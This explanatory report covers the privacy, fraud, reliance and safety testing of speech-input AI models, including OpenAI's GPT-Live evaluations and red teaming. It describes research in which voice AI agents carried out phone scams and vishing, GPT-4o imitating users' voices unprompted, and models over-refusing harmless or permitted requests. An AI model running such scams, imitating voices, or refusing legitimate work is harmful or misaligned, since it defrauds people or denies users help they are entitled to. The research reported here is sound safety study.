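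Employers have moved from sampling calls to scoring all of them. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on wills and estates, uses OpenAI technology to grade every customer call on more than 50 criteria. Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026), which cites The Guardian, reports that managers see pass-or-fail scores for dozens of staff and that the company uses the data to look for ways to increase sales. The firm says the system supports coaching and leaves decisions to people. One employee contrasted it with the occasional compliance check and called it "the thin end of the wedge". The monitoring also affects customers, some of whom have just lost a relative and are discussing the estate.

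People may not know that a machine is listening, and someone calling an ambulance can hardly refuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* that the Seattle Fire Department began using AI from the company Corti on all emergency medical calls in December 2023, without telling the public or holding the review that the city's surveillance ordinance provides for.

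Almost all of these uses need only the words, so a cascade is enough. A speech-input language model helps most when the voice itself matters.

### Naming a speaker

Speaker identification means matching a voice to a particular person. Dedicated programs have long done this by turning a recording into a voiceprint and comparing it with stored voiceprints. A voiceprint is a list of numbers that stays similar each time the same person speaks.

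LEO Technologies now sells such a program, Verus Voice AI, to prisons. Its stated purpose is to catch prisoners who call using someone else's identification number, which protects prisoners whose numbers others take by force. But Stan (2026) points out in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* that the company invites agencies on its product page to upload any voice sample and search all conversations for it. The company says qualified staff review every finding before anyone acts on it.

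ICE has so far requested information about a similar system for immigration detention, but has not bought one. *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the system would combine voice identification with video analysis and detention records. ICE would build the voice profiles from millions of calls it has already recorded, which include the voices of people outside detention who answered. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that ICE told a vendor it had not set a retention period for the profiles.

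General speech-input models are a poor substitute for these programs. In the impostor test from *VoxSafeBench*, where a model must judge whether the same person is speaking, the best model was right in only about three quarters of English cases. GPT-4o also refuses nearly all requests to name a speaker from their voice, but OpenAI wanted it to answer when the words identify the speaker, as with the opening of the Gettysburg Address. It did so in 83% of such cases, up from 70% in an early version, and refused the other 17% without protecting anyone.

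### Guessing what a person is like

Inferring a speaker's traits doesn't require a stored voiceprint. A user can give a model a recording of a stranger and ask how old or how rich the speaker is. Before speech-input models, answering each question required a classifier trained for it.

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on eight traits with 22,064 real recordings, mostly from public lectures with published speaker biographies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models and the percentage of refusals for two of them. Refusals count as wrong answers. Qwen3-Omni-Flash refused less than 2% of the time on every trait.

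| Trait | Qwen3-Omni-Flash, correct | Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct | Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused | GPT-4o Audio, correct | GPT-4o Audio, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 96.4 | 93.9 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 63.4 |
| Accent | 28.4 | 54.1 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 54.4 |
| Age | 20.8 | 38.6 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 25.9 |
| Health | 48.3 | 45.0 | 1.2 | 34.7 | 20.2 |
| Income | 61.2 | 34.6 | 46.3 | 0.1 | 94.2 |
| Education | 58.3 | 9.2 | 29.2 | 20.7 | 65.0 |
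| Social stratum | 8.0 | 47.2 | 5.1 | 15.3 | 49.3 |
| Weight | 40.3 | 39.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Gender is the only trait that most of the models reliably detect from audio. On health, ten of the 13 scored between 43% and 50%, possibly because they gave much the same answer whatever the voice. The researchers checked for this by asking the questions with empty audio. MERaLION, which had the second-highest income score at 51.7%, gave much the same answers with speech as with empty audio. Qwen3-Omni-Flash changed its answers when given speech, so its income score of 61.2% is better evidence that something in the recording is related to income. That could be the microphone or the room rather than the voice, because lectures from one institution may share both, and their speakers may earn similar salaries.

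The speakers' words explain little of the models' accuracy. When the models received only transcripts, even the best scores fell below random guessing, probably because models often said they could not tell. Asking Qwen3-Omni-Flash to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 22.1 points on accent and 10.8 on income, but other models became less accurate. Some of the reported drops are larger than the scores in the main results, so the two experiments must have used different baselines.

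A model that refuses to infer a trait may still be able to infer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined almost half of the income questions but answered 64% of the others correctly. A short written instruction not to infer personal traits raised the average refusal rate of six models from 28% to almost 100% on income questions, but the rate on gender questions stayed below 1%. A product's developer can add such an instruction, but someone who runs an open-weight model to profile strangers will leave it out.

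*The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) combined an audio model and a text model into an agent that inferred private traits better than the simpler methods it was compared with. However, part of the test material came from television dramas, and an actor's voice is weak evidence about real people. Recordings also contain more than the main speaker. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists the exposure of background speakers, nearby conversations and locations as a separate privacy risk, and the people overheard have not chosen to talk to a machine.

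OpenAI's GPT-4o system card distinguishes two kinds of inference about a speaker. "Sensitive trait attribution" covers traits that a listener could plausibly determine from audio, such as accent or nationality. GPT-4o is allowed to give hedged answers about these, such as saying that someone sounds British. "Ungrounded inference" covers traits that audio alone cannot establish, including race, occupation, religion, intelligence, gender identity and criminal history, and GPT-4o should refuse questions about them. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o followed this policy in 84% of tests, compared with 60% for an early version.

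The division is sensible for a model that would otherwise repeat stereotypes. It is less clearly sensible for a trait like income, if models really can guess it better than chance. A wrong guess might lead a lender to turn someone down, but even a correct guess does harm by revealing something the speaker chose not to say. The division is also hard to apply. In the HearSay test, GPT-4o refused more than half of the accent questions, even though the policy allows it to answer them.

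Emotion is harder to judge than gender. In *VoxSafeBench*, Gemini 3 Pro recognised angry speech in only about two thirds of cases. False alarms matter most when someone acts on them immediately. The surveillance company Flock Safety tested street microphones designed to detect human distress, but dropped the feature in July 2026. Guariglia (2026) had objected that it could send armed police to any loud exchange.

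### Does the answer depend on the voice?

A model can act on a trait it infers from a caller's voice without naming that trait. For example, it could give one caller a fuller answer than another because of how they sound, without either of them knowing.

OpenAI checked that GPT-4o's refusals did not vary across 27 English voices, and also measured its accuracy with those voices. On two tests of knowledge and two of common sense, accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower than with the company's own preset voices. However, these tests use questions with one correct answer, so they would not show whether a model suggests different careers or salaries to a man and a woman who ask for the same advice.

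A child may need a more careful answer than an adult, so developers have to decide which differences in treatment are justified. A test that only counts differences would penalise a more careful answer to a child as well as a prejudiced answer.

Unequal transcription accuracy is another, more ordinary source of unfairness. If a recogniser mistranscribes one accent more often than others, an employee with that accent may lose points in an automated call review for words the recogniser got wrong.

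### Fraud that answers back

A cloned voice can persuade people that they know the caller. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone for the real person about 80% of the time. But a recorded message in a cloned voice cannot answer questions, so if the person called asks one, a criminal who wants to continue has to take over the call.

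A speech-input model removes that limit because it can hear the question, reply in about a second and adapt its story to what the person has said. Human fraudsters already do all this, but each can talk to only one person at a time and needs pay and training. A criminal with a model could hold hundreds of conversations at once, in languages the criminal doesn't speak. Some of these scams don't even need a cloned voice, because a victim doesn't expect to recognize the voice of a supposed bank employee.

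In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents Can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) built agents on GPT-4o that succeeded in 36% of attempts overall. Researchers played the victims and went along with the story, so the result shows that the agents could complete the steps of a fraud, but not whether they could convince a wary person. Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) tested persuasion more directly in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-Automated Vishing Attacks*. Their system, a cascade of separate models, persuaded many of 240 participants, including some who had been warned, to reveal information they were supposed to protect. Fraud by conversation therefore does not require a single speech model, although shorter delays and better handling of interruptions make an automated caller harder to recognise.

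Such callers could add to fraud losses that are already large. The US Federal Trade Commission counted $12.5 billion in reported fraud losses in 2024, including $2.95 billion lost to impostors. These totals cover every channel, from email to telephone, and do not separate out losses involving a synthetic voice. Many victims never report a loss, so the true amounts are higher.

Developers of voice products limit impersonation by offering only preset voices. During GPT-4o's testing, however, the model on rare occasions imitated the user's voice without being asked, probably because such a model continues a sequence of sound that includes the user's voice. OpenAI added a classifier that ends the conversation when the output departs from the chosen voice, and reports that it caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests. An accidental imitation heard only by the user does little damage.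 The greater concern is that the model could copy a voice from a few seconds of ordinary conversation. An open-weight model without that check could copy the voice of anyone who answers a phone call.

### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data, including the voice, at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not track its employees' anger by voice, but the ban does not cover tracking customers' anger. The ban also does not cover programs that judge mood from a transcript, because text is not biometric data. A cascade could therefore lawfully make a judgment about an employee that a model that processes the call's audio could not.

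The Act also bans biometric categorisation that infers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with exceptions for law enforcement and for labelling lawfully acquired data. The ban does not cover inferences about age, sex, health or income. European data protection law fills part of the gap by requiring a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to process health data or to identify people by biometric features.

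The United States has no general federal law on biometric privacy. Illinois requires private companies to give written notice and get a written release before they collect a person's voiceprint, and to destroy it within three years of their last contact with that person. This deadline would answer the vendor's question about retention, but the law does not apply to ICE.

Recording laws give callers limited protection. US federal law allows a recording if one party consents, while California and several other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential call. A notice at the start of the call is usually enough, because a person who keeps talking counts as consenting. These laws were written when recordings were made for people to play back, and they give little guidance on whether consent to "quality assurance" covers scoring each sentence or storing a voiceprint.

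The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use them therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent, and recipients can sue for at least $500 per unlawful call. The ruling became less secure in 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that trial courts need not follow the commission's interpretation of the act. The ruling can restrain a company that wants to sell insurance with a talking model, but it is less likely to deter a fraudster abroad who is already breaking more serious laws.

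The largest audio archives are often the hardest to regulate. The EU AI Act does not apply to military or national security uses, and Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* finds that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many rules even when it regulates AI. Cheaper transcription has removed a practical limit on those agencies, and no statute has replaced it.

### Captions use the same technology

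A blanket restriction on machine listening would seriously affect people who depend on it. A deaf person in a meeting needs to see the words immediately and know when the speaker changes. Someone who cannot use a keyboard may rely on speech to write. Tone can matter too, since the caption "great idea" doesn't show whether the speaker was being sarcastic.

Most of this works without the features that make surveillance dangerous. A captioning program can label voices "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" without comparing them with any stored voiceprint, and it can delete the text when the meeting ends. A saved transcript is useful to someone who wants to reread it, but an employer or an investigator can also search it later. US rules for telephone relay services, which include captioned calls for people with hearing loss, forbid the assistants who handle a call from keeping a record of its content after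 it ends.

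## Does speaking with a model make people rely on it more?

The best evidence so far does not show that talking to a model makes people more dependent on it than typing does. In a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT, dependence did not differ significantly between people assigned to voice and people assigned to text. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot fared worse in every condition, but they chose how much to use it, so the extra time may not have been the cause. The trial included only adults and tested an older, turn-based voice mode.

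### Reliance is different from frequent use

In its safety tests, OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean unhealthy emotional dependence on a chatbot or attachment to it. This differs from frequent use, which is measured in minutes or messages. Someone who cannot type may dictate every email to a voice assistant without caring which product they use, while someone who talks to a companion app for ten minutes a night may be unable to sleep without it.

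The difference can show when the product changes. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an AI companion gets a new personality. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, one participant complained to the companion that it no longer sent flowers and poems.

Attachment is not always harmful. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a survey in which frequent users of AI companions were more attached to them, and attachment was associated with both higher well-being and a less clear sense of self. Psychologists also disagree about how strong these bonds are. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful connections but no proof of true attachment or of a distinct addiction.

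### Why voice might matter

A spoken reply can seem more human than a written one. GPT-4o replied about as quickly as a person does in conversation, and during early testing OpenAI noticed users saying things like "This is our last day together." *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) attributes strong attachment to a combination of reciprocity, perceived empathy, validation, lack of judgment and constant availability. Text chatbots offer all of these, but a warm voice could make the empathy more convincing, especially if the model responds to sadness in the user's voice.

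Speaking with a model could also make people rely on it less. A person in a shared bedroom can type about a breakup without being overheard. Speech also requires continuous attention, while a typed chat can continue between other tasks all day, so spoken sessions may be shorter. Experiments are needed to determine whether speech increases or decreases reliance overall.

### The 2025 randomised trial

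Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the trial together. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), gives further details. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study and received $100 each. Participants were split almost evenly between men and women, and nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before.

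Participants used a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes: text, Advanced Voice Mode with a neutral, professional personality, or Advanced Voice Mode with a more engaging one. They also assigned each person one of three daily tasks: discussing a personal topic (such as a treasured memory), discussing a practical topic (such as saving money), or having a conversation with no set topic. This produced nine groups of about 109 people each.

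Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, social contact with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it from 1 to 5. They first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so the before-and-after figures exclude any earlier change.

| Comparison | Who determined the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | The researchers, at random | No significant effect on any of the four outcomes |
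| Personal, practical or open-ended conversations | The researchers, at random | No significant effect on any of the four outcomes |
| More or less time with the chatbot | The participants | More time went with worse outcomes |
| More or less trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it | The participants' own attitudes | More trust and attraction went with more dependence and problematic use |

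Only the first two rows can show cause and effect. They make a large average effect of voice unlikely, at least over four weeks of mostly brief use, but the trial could have missed a small one. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison between two modes has a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations either way (the standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary).

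Many accounts of the trial give a different result because they rely on an earlier analysis. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT team, linked voice use to better well-being after brief use and worse outcomes after prolonged daily use. The revised paper by Fang and colleagues no longer reports a significant effect of mode.

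The earlier analysis also had a weakness, because it controlled for time spent when comparing the modes, and the mode may itself affect how long people talk. If an engaging voice doubled people's time with the chatbot, and the extra time made them lonelier, comparing people who had spent equal time would hide that harm. Engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users, which is weak evidence of such an effect on time. But this tenth is only about 98 people, or 11 per condition on average, so a few individuals could have put that condition first.

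### What changed with heavy use

Most participants spent little more than the required 140 minutes over the month, while a few spent far more. Phang and colleagues found that the heaviest users had significantly less social contact by the end, and significantly more emotional dependence and problematic use. Across all participants, the correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.22, so differences in time account for about 5% of the variation in that change.

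People who had less social contact at the start used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), so having less contact may lead to use as well as result from it. Heavy use still predicted less contact at the end after the researchers controlled for starting contact. However, an event during the month, such as a breakup or a move to a new city, could have both increased use and reduced contact.

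On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks but also socialised less. Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT caused either change. The results also exclude the 61% of recruits who did not finish.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison for AI assistants in general. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people returned to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). People on the longer break also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

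Most of these participants used AI mainly for productivity, and some said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI. A chatbot may therefore reduce human contact because it is convenient, even if the user has no emotional bond with it. A voice assistant might do this more often, because people can use it when their hands are full. For example, a cook might ask it a question instead of calling to someone in the next room. This is a guess, since the study did not test voice separately.

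### People who choose voice

Outside the trial, Phang and colleagues found that most of the emotional cues they looked for, such as seeking support or using pet names, were three to ten times as common in voice conversations with ChatGPT as in typed ones. They used a language model to search for these cues in 398,707 conversations from late 2024.

In the trial, where people could not choose their mode, there was no clear evidence that voice users expressed more emotion. The model showed more emotional cues in text than in either voice mode. The most likely explanation for the gap outside the trial, and the one the researchers favour, is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

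Among the two older voice modes, emotional cues were slightly more common in Standard Voice Mode, the cascade, than in Advanced Voice Mode, although the cascade's text model never receives the user's tone. People evidently talk about their feelings even when the model cannot hear their tone. Phang and colleagues suggest that users may not yet have been used to the newer Advanced Voice Mode.

The main analysis covered more than 3 million conversations and compared heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of its users. Heavy users were those who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, most showed any given cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a few showed it in more than half. Over time, the cues mostly stayed level or became less common, but they increased for a small group.

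The researchers also received 4,076 survey replies. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the replies may not represent voice users well.

### Full-duplex models are a different product

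The trial tested Advanced Voice Mode, which waited for the user to finish before it replied, so it cannot show how GPT-Live affects people. GPT-Live can say "mhmm" while someone is talking and stay quiet while they think. It replies only slightly sooner than the older mode, so any new effect on users would probably come more from these behaviours than from speed.

OpenAI reports that people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. People might talk for longer if a conversation is more pleasant, or finish sooner if it is smoother. A preference formed in such short conversations is not evidence that people would depend on the model after a month of use.

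OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.82 for emotional reliance, compared with 0.88 for the older model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The score rates the model's answers to difficult prompts, so even a clear change would not show whether users had become more dependent. OpenAI has announced longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance among actual users, which could address that question if the company publishes the results.

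### Hearing a child or a person crying

Both parts of the MIT and OpenAI research excluded people who said they were under 18. Yet nearly three quarters of teenagers have tried an AI companion at least once, according to De Freitas. Voice also lets children too young to type use these products. OpenAI lists bedtime stories among the uses of ChatGPT's voice features, so a young child may be listening through an adult's account.

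A child's voice is useful evidence of age that account details may not provide. In *VoxSafeBench*, Gemini 3 Pro usually recognised a child's voice but often failed to adjust its answers. Adjusting them more often would protect more children, but it would also change the answers given to adults whom the model mistakes for children.

Suppose that 5% of speakers are children, and that a system recognises 83% of them, as Gemini did, but also mistakes 5% of adults for children. Out of 1,000 speakers, it would flag about 42 children and 48 adults. Some adults would be misjudged more often than others, and one with an unusually high voice could be refused ordinary information every day. OpenAI had testers try child-like voices on GPT-Live before releasing it, but does not report how often the model misjudged a speaker's age.

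Crying poses a similar problem. The classifiers in the ChatGPT usage study worked from transcripts, so they would have missed it. A model that detects sobbing could ask whether the user is safe, but people also cry at films, and the sound may come from someone else in the room.

The right response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A gentle question does little harm if the model is wrong. Ending the conversation could leave a distressed person feeling rejected, and a mistaken alert to a parent could reveal something a teenager said in private. These steps need stronger evidence than the sound of a voice, such as what the person says when asked. GPT-Live's safeguards include spoken crisis messages and, for linked teenage accounts, possible alerts to parents.

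### The case for spoken companionship

For some people, a speech model may be better than the alternatives they have. A housebound person who cannot type may use one for hours because it provides conversation and practical help that nobody else is there to give. It would be a mistake to count those hours as a sign of unhealthy reliance. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that social relationships with a model might benefit lonely people but might also affect healthy relationships.

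Some evidence suggests a benefit. PsyPost describes a study in which talking to the companion chatbot Replika eased loneliness. In the early analysis of the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who began with high emotional dependence and problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text. The tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme when measured again does not explain this difference, because it should affect both modes. The finding needs confirmation, since the revised paper reports no significant effect of mode.

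Other studies are less encouraging. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that exchanging daily texts with a random person reduced loneliness over time, while chatting with a highly supportive chatbot did not. An observational study by Folk and Dunn, summarised by PsyPost, suggests that turning to a chatbot when lonely may make loneliness worse. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being.

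These studies do not isolate the effect of voice, and their results may not apply to people who already have little human contact. Petrova's result is a good reason to offer a lonely person a human correspondent first, but a weaker reason to take a voice companion away from someone who has no human correspondent and could not type to one.

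## How are deployed speech models tested and safeguarded?

OpenAI tests its voice models on difficult spoken prompts before release, then deploys them with checks that can stop a reply partway through. By OpenAI's own scores, the GPT-Live models of July 2026 give far fewer unsafe answers about illicit behaviour than the models they replaced, but do no better with real users who show signs of emotional reliance. Most of these checks run on OpenAI's servers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its safety training but none of the checks.

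### Tests on recordings of real users

The GPT-Live system card covers GPT-Live-1, which became the default for paying ChatGPT users, and GPT-Live-1 mini, which became the default for free users. OpenAI compared each with the matching model behind Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), using one set of real prompts and one set of synthetic prompts.

The real prompts come from users who agreed to share their voice conversations. OpenAI removed recordings that users had deleted or opted out of sharing, stripped personal details and transcribed the audio. It then generated a response from each model and graded it for safety, with higher scores meaning safer responses. If the scores are shares of acceptable answers, like the not-unsafe scores for GPT-4o, then 0.97 means three unacceptable answers per 100 prompts.

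| Real prompts | AVM mini | GPT-Live-1 mini | AVM | GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Personal data | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The large model's failures on illicit behaviour fell from 26 per 100 prompts to 3, and the mini's fell from 40 to 6. This category accounts for almost all of the large model's overall improvement. The model's average score across the other five categories rose only from 0.918 to 0.922, because a loss on emotional reliance nearly offset a gain on self-harm.

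The mini improved on both self-harm and mental health, and the average gap between the tiers shrank from 0.07 to 0.03. But the mini, which free users get, still does worse than the large model in conversations where a bad answer can do the most damage. It fails on 8 of 100 self-harm prompts, compared with 4 for the large model, and on 16 of 100 mental-health prompts, compared with 10.

OpenAI describes the large model's fall on emotional reliance, from 0.88 to 0.82, as not statistically significant. It does not publish the number of prompts, but the statement allows a rough estimate. If each model answered n separate prompts, the standard error of the difference would be:

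Standard error = √((0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) / n)

A difference of 0.06 becomes statistically significant at the usual 5% level with about 270 prompts. The test probably had fewer, although this threshold would shift if both models answered the same prompts. With 200 prompts, the result would be compatible with anything from a fall of 13 points to a rise of one. The test was therefore too small to show whether GPT-Live-1 handles emotional reliance worse than its predecessor. The gain on illicit behaviour is large enough that 100 prompts would have established it.

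The choice of prompts also favours the new models. OpenAI built each category around cases in which the AVM models had not given ideal answers, and a test built from one model's weak spots tends to produce better scores for models with different ones. AVM still scored 0.96 in two categories, so many of its less-than-ideal answers evidently did not count as unsafe. Even so, if GPT-Live-1 scores lower than AVM on these prompts, the drop deserves more attention than the same drop on a neutral test.

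### Tests on synthetic prompts

For the second set, OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies, aiming at difficult and rare cases, and converted them to speech.

| Synthetic prompts | AVM mini | GPT-Live-1 mini | AVM | GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
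| Personal data | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.97 |

Both tiers improved in every category and now average 0.95 and 0.94. Among the older AVM models, the larger one was again no safer overall, since both averaged 0.72 and the mini did considerably better on sexual content and gore. Mental health remains the weakest category, with 16 failures per 100 prompts for the large model and 19 for the mini.

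The large model's score on emotional reliance rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic prompts but fell on real ones. OpenAI's general explanation for such differences is that synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are more ambiguous, have longer histories and include users who keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. This explanation fits emotional reliance well, because a synthetic user can say in one sentence that the chatbot is the only friend they need, while a real user may come back every evening to talk about their day without sending any single message that looks alarming.

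The synthetic prompts may also resemble the training material, because OpenAI wrote them from the same kind of policy that its models learn to follow. A high score could therefore partly reflect familiarity with how those policies describe a problem. The real prompts are a better guide to how the models treat users, although they are less varied and biased against the older models.

### From test scores to actual use

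Neither set measures how often ChatGPT gives unsafe answers in practice. If 1,000 free users a week raised self-harm in a way as difficult as the real test prompts, 80 of them would get an unsafe answer at the mini's score of 0.92. With 100,000 such users, the number would be 8,000. For text models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) likewise distinguishes offline tests on hard conversations from online measurements of how common a problem is. OpenAI can also measure this online for voice, because its monitoring covers GPT-Live, but GPT-Live's system card contains no such figure.

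OpenAI tested GPT-Live as ChatGPT uses it, with the ability to delegate requests to a second model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. A safe answer may therefore have come from either model. This could explain part of the pattern in the scores, because GPT-Live might delegate a technical question about a crime but would normally handle an emotional conversation itself. A test without delegation would show whether delegation affected the scores, but OpenAI published none. The scores may not apply to other companies' products, because developers who build on GPT-Live-1 can choose a different second model.

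The new card has no equivalent of the "not over-refuse" score that OpenAI published for GPT-4o, so the improvement on illicit behaviour is harder to judge. A model could reach 0.97 by recognising criminal requests more accurately, or by also refusing legitimate requests from locksmiths, chemistry students and crime novelists.

The GPT-Live card also has no scores for refusing to identify speakers, handling questions about their traits, or adapting an answer to a child's voice. OpenAI published success rates for the first two for GPT-4o. It is also unclear whether the models received audio or transcripts in the test on real prompts. OpenAI calls the test "voice-native", which suggests audio, but describes transcribing each recording before generating the response. If the models received only the transcripts, the test did not measure how they handle spoken input. For the synthetic prompts,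 OpenAI states that the input was audio.

At launch, GPT-Live could not use video or screen sharing, so OpenAI kept the older Standard and Advanced Voice Mode available for those features. Users who wanted to show ChatGPT something through the camera therefore still talked to a model with lower scores.

ChatGPT has since moved to GPT-Live-1.1, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it. The July scores can't replace that card's results, because safety can change between generations. In the July scores, one category improved greatly from one generation to the next and another may have worsened.

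### What the testers tried

Red teaming means having people try to provoke failures. For GPT-Live, OpenAI had internal and external testers work in several languages. It switched off all system-level safeguards, the checks outside the model, so any safe behaviour the testers saw came from the model itself. The testers began with a version that had no safety training, to get a baseline, and completed two more rounds as training progressed.

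The testers covered these areas:

- child-like voices
- impersonation
- identifying a speaker
- identifying sensitive traits
- self-harm
- emotional reliance
- scams and manipulation
- changes to the audio itself

Early results led OpenAI to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. Voice cloning and impersonation needed less work because the model already followed the policy without special training. OpenAI reports that the later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust, but does not give the number of attempts or failures. The test on real prompts casts some doubt on that conclusion for emotional reliance, since the large model's score fell and the mini's stayed at 0.78.

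OpenAI reported in its GPT-4o system card that it used more than 100 external testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. In the final phase, they held live conversations with the model through the phone app, so they also encountered problems that prepared recordings would miss.

### Catastrophic risks and the second model

OpenAI also assesses each major model under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on capabilities that could contribute to severe harm. The framework tracks three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model rated "High" needs stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither GPT-Live model could plausibly reach the High rating for any of these risks when working without delegation.

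OpenAI's reasoning differs by risk. For biology and chemistry, it relies on the safeguards of the model to which GPT-Live delegates work, on monitors that can end a call, and on action against users who repeatedly abuse the service. For cyberattacks, it adds that GPT-Live cannot run code and has little access to tools except through other models. OpenAI did not run the tests for self-improvement because GPT-Live scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of general ability.

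Not repeating every dangerous-capability test on a weaker model is sensible, but the weak point is the handover from the voice model to the second model. The second model's safeguards apply only to the task it receives, and a voice model that shortens a long conversation to a brief request may leave out the remark that made the request suspicious. OpenAI has not published a separate test of this step.

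OpenAI also limited its conclusion about cyberattacks to the launch version and promised to reassess it before enabling more tools. Two months later, it released GPT-Live-1 to developers, who can connect it to telephone lines and pair it with other models and tools that carry out actions. The resulting systems have different capabilities from the one assessed in July.

Persuasion is not among the three tracked risks, although it may be the one that speech affects most. OpenAI tracked it in 2024 and rated GPT-4o "Medium" for persuasion and "Low" for cyberattacks and biological threats. The Medium rating came from written text. In a study with over 3,800 participants, OpenAI measured how far the model's voice and human speakers shifted people's political preferences. The model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its live conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations,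 so OpenAI rated the voice as low risk. GPT-Live holds much smoother conversations than GPT-4o did, so those percentages are weak evidence of how persuasive it is, and the July card contains no new measurement.

### Checks during a conversation

The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI trained GPT-Live with the same infrastructure as its text models, added safety training in areas important for voice, and taught it age-appropriate behaviour. Training adds no delay to a conversation because it happens beforehand. Independent tests of other models have shown the limits of training, since those models follow rules about words much more reliably than rules about voices. Training can also make a model too cautious. GPT-4o declined almost a fifth of the harmless spoken requests in the main test in its system card.

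OpenAI also checks the words themselves. For GPT-4o, it ran its existing text moderation model over transcripts of both the user's speech and the model's. The GPT-Live system checks both sides continuously during the conversation. Using transcripts lets the company reuse classifiers it has refined on text for years, but a transcript omits sobbing and a child's pitch. It can also be wrong, especially for speakers whose accents or languages recognisers handle badly. A missing word can hide a threat or make harmless speech look like one, so the classifiers miss more threats and raise more false alarms for these speakers.

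Checking live speech also involves a trade-off between speed and context. Someone who begins "I want to kill" may continue with "the program that is slowing down my computer", and a classifier that acts on the first four words would interrupt unnecessarily. Waiting for more context is also risky, because any reply the model has already begun keeps playing. In tests of Voxtral Realtime, the most accurate setting had a delay of 2.4 seconds. At 150 words a minute, the user would hear about six more words of the reply in that time.

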